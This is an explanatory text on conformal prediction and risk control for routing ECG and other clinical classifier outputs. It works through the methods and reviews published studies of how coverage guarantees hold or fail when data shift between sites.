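To find these failures, someone has to check accepted recordings regularly. Suppose a cardiologist labels 20 random ones a week, and the clinic investigates if five or more errors turn up in four weeks. If the true error rate is 2%, this rule causes a false alarm in about 2% of four-week periods. If the rate has risen to 8%, the rule detects the rise within four weeks 78% of the time. At that rate, a clinic that accepts 900 recordings in those four weeks would have given about 72 people a wrong result.

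## Conformal prediction and risk control

A clinic can also use the labelled recordings it collects for a safety check to set a threshold with a mathematical guarantee. The method is conformal prediction, which *Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing* (2026) says Vladimir Vovk and collaborators pioneered in the 1990s. It turns a classifier's scores into a set of labels that contains the correct one with a chosen probability, such as 90%. A router can accept the answer if the set has exactly one label and send all other recordings on. However, the guarantee applies to the sets across all recordings, not to the accepted answers alone, and it can fail when the patients or the recorder change.

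### Split conformal prediction step by step

The most common version, split conformal prediction, keeps the classifier as it is and needs $n$ labelled recordings that played no part in training.

1. Give each of these calibration recordings a score $s$, usually one minus the probability that the classifier assigned to the correct label. A high score means that the classifier did badly.
2. Choose the share of misses to allow, $\alpha$. For 90% coverage, $\alpha$ is 0.10.
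3. Sort the scores and take the $r$-th smallest as the limit $q$, where

$$r = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$$

4. For a new recording, output every label $k$ with $1 - p_k \le q$.
5. Accept the answer if the set contains one label. Otherwise, send the recording on.

With 99 calibration recordings and 90% coverage, $r$ is $100 \times 0.9 = 90$, so $q$ is the 90th smallest score. If the new recording comes from the same source as the other 99, its score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. It has one of the lowest 90 ranks with probability 0.90, and in those cases the set contains the correct label. If $r$ is larger than $n$, the method has to output every label. With 99 recordings, this happens whenever the coverage target is above 99%.

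Suppose $q$ is 0.70, so every label with a probability of at least 0.30 enters the set. A recording with probabilities of 0.67 for "normal rhythm", 0.24 for "atrial fibrillation" and 0.09 for "other rhythm" gets the single label "normal rhythm", and the router accepts it. A recording with probabilities of 0.50, 0.45 and 0.05 gets two labels and goes to a clinician. If $q$ were 0.40, a label would need a probability of at least 0.60, and the second recording would get an empty set, which is also a reason for review.

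With only two labels, this router is an ordinary confidence threshold. It accepts answers with confidence above 0.70 if $q$ is 0.70, and at least 0.70 if $q$ is 0.30. Conformal prediction therefore changes how the developer chooses the threshold, but the threshold is just as vulnerable to a new recorder that inflates the scores.

### What the guarantee covers

For a new recording $X$ with correct label $Y$ and predicted set $C(X)$, the guarantee is

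$$P\bigl(Y \in C(X)\bigr) \ge 1 - \alpha$$

Conformal prediction requires the calibration recordings and the new one to be exchangeable, meaning that they were equally likely to arrive in any order. This condition fails when the calibration recordings come from a hospital and the new one comes from a handheld device, or when the calibration set has several recordings from each of a few patients and the new one comes from a different patient.

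The probability is an average over patients and over all the calibration sets that the clinic might have collected, but a clinic normally collects only one. *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory* (2025) shows on tissue images that coverage with one small calibration set can easily fall well below the target. With 99 calibration recordings and a 90% target, about one clinic in six would have a true coverage below 87%, even without a change of site. With 999 recordings, only about 0.2% of clinics would.

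The guarantee also does not limit the accepted-case error to 10%. Suppose a method with 90% coverage handles 1,000 patients, misses the correct label for 100 of them and gives 700 a single label. If all the misses are among the single-label sets, 100 of the 700 accepted answers are wrong, or 14.3%. With two possible labels and no empty sets, this is always the case, because a set with both labels cannot miss. In general,

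$$\text{accepted-case error} \le \frac{\text{share of misses}}{\text{share of single-label sets}}$$

The limit on the error rate of single-label answers becomes very loose when single-label sets are rare. *A Leakage-Proof Benchmark and Conformal Selective Triage for Electrohysterogram-Based Preterm Birth Prediction* (2026) used electrical signals from the uterus to predict whether a baby would be born early. Coverage was close to its 90% target, but 72.7% of the sets contained both outcomes. If coverage was exactly 90%, about 37% of the single-label answers were wrong. The paper recommends reporting coverage together with the accuracy of single-label answers, which is the figure needed for routing.

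### Separate thresholds for diagnoses and groups

Class-conditional conformal prediction calculates a separate $q$ for each diagnosis, using only the calibration recordings with that diagnosis, so each diagnosis has its own coverage guarantee. These guarantees still hold under a prevalence shift, because the distribution of scores within each diagnosis does not change.

The error rate among accepted cases can still be very high. Suppose 20 of 1,000 people in a screening programme have atrial fibrillation, coverage is 90% both for people with the condition and for people without it, and no prediction set is empty. Then 98 of the 980 people without atrial fibrillation get a set that contains only "atrial fibrillation". At most 18 people with the condition get the same set, so at least 84% of the accepted reports of atrial fibrillation are wrong.

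For 95% coverage, class-conditional calibration also needs at least 19 examples of each diagnosis. With fewer, the method has to include that diagnosis in every prediction set. If a diagnosis is present in 1% of recordings, getting 19 examples means labelling about 1,900 recordings.

The same approach works for groups that the clinic can identify in advance, such as recordings from each type of device, and is then called Mondrian calibration. It prevents the average from hiding one group's errors, as long as each group looks the same at the new site as it did during calibration.

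### Weights and running corrections

Weighted conformal prediction tries to correct for an input shift. It gives each calibration recording a weight equal to the density ratio, $w(x) = p_t(x)/p_s(x)$, which measures how much more common such a trace is at the target site than at the source. The limit $q$ is then the smallest value for which

$$\frac{\sum_{i:\,s_i \le q} w(x_i)}{\sum_i w(x_i) + w(x)} \ge 1 - \alpha$$

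If noisy traces make up 10% of recordings at the source and 50% at the target, each noisy calibration recording counts five times and each clean one 0.56 times. The method assumes that the relation between trace and diagnosis stays the same. It needs no labels from the new clinic, but it requires an estimate of the density ratio, which is difficult to get when a twelve-lead ECG contains 60,000 measurements. If the new recorder produces traces that never occurred at the source, the calibration set has no matching recordings to reweight.

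Adaptive conformal inference corrects the threshold as new cases arrive. After case $t$, it changes the allowed share of misses:

$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \gamma(\alpha - \text{err}_t)$$

Here $\text{err}_t$ is 1 if the set missed the correct label and 0 otherwise. With a target of 0.10 and $\gamma = 0.01$, a miss lowers $\alpha_t$ by 0.009, which makes later sets larger, and a hit raises it by 0.001. These changes balance when one set in ten misses the correct label.

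This requires the correct label for every case, or at least for a random sample. A clinic that uses a router mostly gets labels for the recordings sent to review. With two possible diagnoses, the prediction sets for these recordings contain both labels, so they never miss the correct one. If the clinic updated $\alpha_t$ from these recordings alone, each review would raise $\alpha_t$, and the router would accept more and more answers until empty sets began to appear. This would happen no matter how many accepted answers were wrong.

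In *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift*, Lee (2026) tested adaptive conformal inference on supply-chain records from before and during the COVID-19 pandemic. The method restored average coverage after severe shifts, but its prediction sets became much less informative. For an ECG router, larger sets would mean sending more recordings for review.

### Controlling a chosen kind of error

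Conformal risk control replaces the yes-or-no question of whether the set missed the label with any loss that has an upper limit $B$ and never increases when the set gets larger. With an average loss of $\hat R$ on the calibration recordings, it produces the smallest sets for which

$$\frac{n}{n+1}\hat R + \frac{B}{n+1} \le \alpha$$

With 99 calibration recordings, $B = 1$ and a target of 0.10, the average loss on those recordings may be at most 0.091, or nine misses in 99. Taking the 90th smallest score gives the same result. *Smarter Together* (2025) uses risk control to set a separate threshold for each class in physiological signals, such as each sleep stage in an electroencephalogram (EEG), a recording of the brain's electrical activity.

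The accepted-case error does not qualify as a loss for conformal risk control because it can increase when the prediction sets get larger. Suppose a router accepts only single-label sets, and one of the ten it accepts is wrong. If larger sets turn five of the nine correct labels into pairs, the router accepts only five answers, one of which is wrong, and the error doubles from 10% to 20%.

A related method, learn-then-test, can handle such an error. The developer fixes a list of candidate thresholds beforehand, tests each on labelled recordings and uses only those that pass. Testing many candidates makes it more likely that one passes by luck, so each test must be stricter. With 20 candidates and a simple correction, the 2% safety check requires 297 error-free recordings instead of 149.

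Li and Yu (2026), in *Certify, Report, or Refuse*, used such tests to limit harmful actions, such as sending a patient with melanoma to routine follow-up. Coverage cannot rule out these actions, because a prediction set may include melanoma and still lead to the wrong action. On chest X-rays, their method reduced harmful actions in severe cases from 4.68% to 0.54%, mostly by choosing more cautious actions, which raised the average cost in their model. For a rare skin cancer, they found no errors in 42 cases but could show only that the error rate was below 21.6%, because they were testing many claims at once. They also describe conformal triage, which sorts cases into high-risk, low-risk and uncertain groups and guarantees how often the first two labels are correct. This guarantee is closer to what a router needs than ordinary coverage is.

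### Lists of possible ECG findings

Pham, Nguyen and colleagues, in *Evidence-Augmented Conformal Risk Control with Verifier-Gated LLM Reporting*, applied risk control to 23 diagnostic categories in PTB-XL. Their system gives the clinician a list of findings to check. The loss is the share of a recording's true findings that the list leaves out, so a list with three of four true findings has a loss of 0.25. They trained the network on eight of PTB-XL's ten parts, set the threshold on the ninth and tested it on the tenth, with no patient in more than one part.

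| Target for missed findings | Missed in the test | Findings per list | Micro-F1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.05 | 0.054 | 4.13 | 0.468 |
| 0.10 | 0.100 | 2.92 | 0.568 |
| 0.20 | 0.201 | 1.95 | 0.645 |

The system missed almost exactly the intended share of findings, as the theory predicts when calibration and test recordings come from the same collection. But its lists were long, and about 58% of the findings listed at the 0.10 target were false, as calculated from the F1 score and the average of about 1.37 true findings per test recording.

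The average loss can also hide missed cases of a rare diagnosis. Only eight of the roughly 2,200 test recordings showed Wolff-Parkinson-White syndrome, an extra electrical connection in the heart that can cause dangerously fast rhythms. Missing all eight would add at most 0.4 percentage points to the average loss. Pham and colleagues acknowledge that some missed findings are more serious than others but leave separate targets for each diagnosis to future work.

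A second version of the system also looks up the ten most similar ECGs in the training data and favours findings those ECGs share. In one case, it shortened a list from seven findings to five without losing any of the four true ones. Across the test set, the average list at the 0.10 target shrank only from 2.92 findings to 2.86.

Pham and colleagues suggest that the system could process the most credible ECGs automatically and defer the rest. Their credibility score is higher for ECGs with short lists, support from similar ECGs and no quality warning in the database. When ECGs were ranked by this score, the share of missed findings, averaged over all acceptance rates, was 0.0952, compared with about 0.100 for accepting recordings at random. The ranking therefore adds very little on average, although it did find a small group with low risk. The guarantee applies to all recordings together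 and does not cover the accepted group.

Dzikowicz, Garcia and colleagues (2025), in the conference abstract *Conformal Prediction Improves Acute Myocardial Infarction Identification From 12-Lead ECGs*, sorted ECGs into high risk of a heart attack, low risk and uncertain. They used thresholds intended to keep the error rate below 10%.

| Method | Answered | AUC |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No conformal step | 100% | 0.923 |
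| Split conformal | 84.8% | 0.932 |
| Class-conditional | 86.7% | 0.943 |
| Learn-then-test | 77.3% | 0.861 |

The paper concludes that conformal methods improved discrimination, but learn-then-test had a lower AUC than the original model even though it left out the most ECGs. The abstract does not give the error rate among the ECGs that were kept, so it is unclear whether any method met its target.

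Neither study reports a test outside PTB-XL. Pham and colleagues warn that a shift in the data could break the guarantee, and they call for tests at other sites and with other equipment. MathWorks' *Uncertainty Quantification for ECG Signal Classification*, a software example for detecting atrial fibrillation, checks for out-of-distribution inputs before the conformal step.

The uncertainty test that Sološenko and colleagues used on wristband pulse waves was conformal, but they calibrated it only on clean signals. Its guarantee therefore did not apply to signals from a displaced wristband, and the test failed to flag most of the raw-signal network's misses on those signals.

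### EEG from familiar and unfamiliar patients

*Making Conformal Predictors Robust in Healthcare Settings* (Chatterjee, Razin and colleagues, 2026) tested conformal methods on EEG recordings. In one task, a network classified short segments into six kinds of event. With a coverage target of 80%, standard split conformal prediction covered 53% of segments. A method that calibrates each segment on the most similar calibration segments covered 87%, and the average prediction set grew only from 0.90 to 1.22 labels.

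Chatterjee and colleagues call this personalised calibration, but the method finds similar segments and does not require labels from the patient in question. They split the segments at random in this test, so segments from one patient could appear in both the calibration and test data. The most similar segments may therefore often have come from the same person.

The 53% coverage is also hard to explain, because a random division should make the calibration and test segments exchangeable, and split conformal prediction should then cover about 80%. Chatterjee and colleagues do not explain the shortfall, which might come from how they measured coverage or from an error in the procedure. The gain of 34 percentage points is therefore weak evidence for the method.

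When the test patients differed from the calibration patients, every method fell well short of the target on this task. Calibrating on similar segments produced prediction sets that were too small. Weighting by density ratio performed about the same as the standard method in both tests, which Chatterjee and colleagues attribute to the difficulty of estimating the ratio for complex signals. A clinic with new ECG patients could face the same problem.

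### Kidney disease predictions at another hospital

A much larger drop occurred in a study of kidney disease that used laboratory values and medical histories instead of signals. Eniolade (2026), in *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction*, trained five classifiers on patients from a hospital in India and calibrated the sets on 60 others, with a target of 90%. He then tested them on 61 patients from the same collection and 97 from Boston.

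| Classifier | Coverage, India | Coverage, Boston | Single-label sets, India | Single-label sets, Boston |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Logistic regression | 80.3% | 23.7% | 93.4% | 100% |
| Random forest | 96.7% | 20.6% | 96.7% | 80.4% |
| XGBoost | 96.7% | 22.7% | 96.7% | 47.4% |
| Support vector machine | 91.8% | 21.6% | 91.8% | 93.8% |
| Naive Bayes | 98.4% | 24.7% | 100% | 99.0% |

Logistic regression gave each Boston patient a single label, and a router would have accepted all of these labels even though 76% were wrong. Its coverage of 23.7% equals the share of Boston patients with kidney disease, so it may have labelled everyone as ill.

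This test was extreme because kidney disease was much less common in Boston (23.7%) than in India (62.5%), and seven of the 24 inputs were missing from the Boston data. Eniolade filled them in with typical values from India. The classifiers ranked the Boston patients about as well as chance, so no threshold could have made their predictions useful. Eniolade calls it a stress test and does not claim that it estimates performance in a real clinic.

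Recalibrating with labels from a new site can restore coverage if the classifier is still accurate there. *High performance white blood cell classification using ensemble CNNs* recalibrated a network on 1,000 labelled images from an outside collection and tested it on another 1,000. Coverage was 90.2% for a target of 90% and 94.6% for a target of 95%. At the 95% target, 6.4% of the prediction sets for the outside images contained more than one label, compared with none in the original collection. The new site would therefore have needed more reviews.

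### Good average coverage with most deaths missed

*Missingness-Aware Conformal Prediction Under Cross-Hospital Distribution Shift* (You, Ou and colleagues, 2026) predicts deaths in intensive care from first-day records. It uses 106,488 records from 82 American hospitals and tests on hospitals not used for training or calibration. With XGBoost, one of its three models, coverage at the test hospitals was 89.5%, against a target of 90%.

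Yet the sets included death for only 16.1% of the patients who died. Fewer than 11% of patients died, so a method can miss most deaths and still cover nearly 90% of all patients. At these rates, if 100 of 1,000 patients died, 84 of the 105 misses would be patients who died.

In a study by You and colleagues, multiplying the predicted odds of death by four and recalibrating raised coverage of deaths to 59.3%, while dividing the odds by four lowered it to 2.4%. Overall coverage stayed between 89.4% and 89.6%, and the ranking of patients did not change. Temperature scaling has no effect here because, with two labels, it leaves every set the same after recalibration. The prevalence correction for an ECG classifier also multiplies the odds, so it could change which patients the sets miss without changing average coverage.

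Calibrating separately by outcome and level of predicted risk raised coverage of deaths to 90.8%, but the prediction sets for 63.7% of patients then contained both labels. A router that accepted only single-label sets would have sent nearly two thirds of patients for review.

You et al. also calibrated separately for patients with and without a particular measurement. Across all test hospitals together, this brought coverage in the worse of the two groups closer to the target for all three models. Within individual hospitals, the improvement was smaller for two models, and the third did slightly worse, though this could be chance. One reason for the difference is that errors in opposite directions cancel out when hospitals are pooled. If coverage is 95% at one hospital and 85% at another of the same size, the average meets a 90% target even though neither hospital has 90% coverage. An ECG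 developer who calibrates separately for each recorder should therefore also check coverage at each clinic.

### Falling coverage as an alarm

Eniolade argues that conformal prediction is useful even when the guarantee fails, because an operator who sees coverage fall from 97% to 22% knows immediately that the model is outside its valid domain. A fall this large is easy to confirm, since four or more misses among ten patients occur about 1% of the time if coverage is 90% and more than 99% of the time if it is 24%.

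But the operator cannot measure coverage without the correct labels. In the kidney study, staff could have clearly seen a problem from the sets alone for only one or two of the five classifiers. More than half of XGBoost's sets in Boston were empty, which staff would notice. With logistic regression, the share of single-label sets rose from 93% to 100%, so the output looked more certain while coverage fell from 80% to 24%.

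Statistical tests that compare unlabelled inputs can detect a change but may not show how much harm it does. In Lee's supply-chain study, such tests detected a shift in all eight tasks, while the loss of coverage ranged from 0.1 to 77.1 percentage points. Classifiers that relied heavily on one input tended to lose more coverage, and a developer can check for such reliance in advance. However, the relationship was strong for one kind of decision-tree model and weak for a neural network, so this check would be of little help with most ECG classifiers, which are neural networks.

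Detecting a smaller fall in coverage takes more labels. Suppose a cardiologist labels 100 random recordings, and the clinic investigates if 16 or more prediction sets miss the correct label. This rule would detect a fall in coverage from 90% to 80% about 87% of the time, and would raise a false alarm about 4% of the time when coverage is still 90%. In the intensive-care study, however, overall coverage was 89.5%, so even a perfect measurement of it would have given no reason to investigate the missed deaths.

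A clinic can also use the same 100 labels to check how many accepted answers are wrong and which diagnoses the router misses. These checks measure the router's safety more directly than coverage does, and they require no extra work from the cardiologist.
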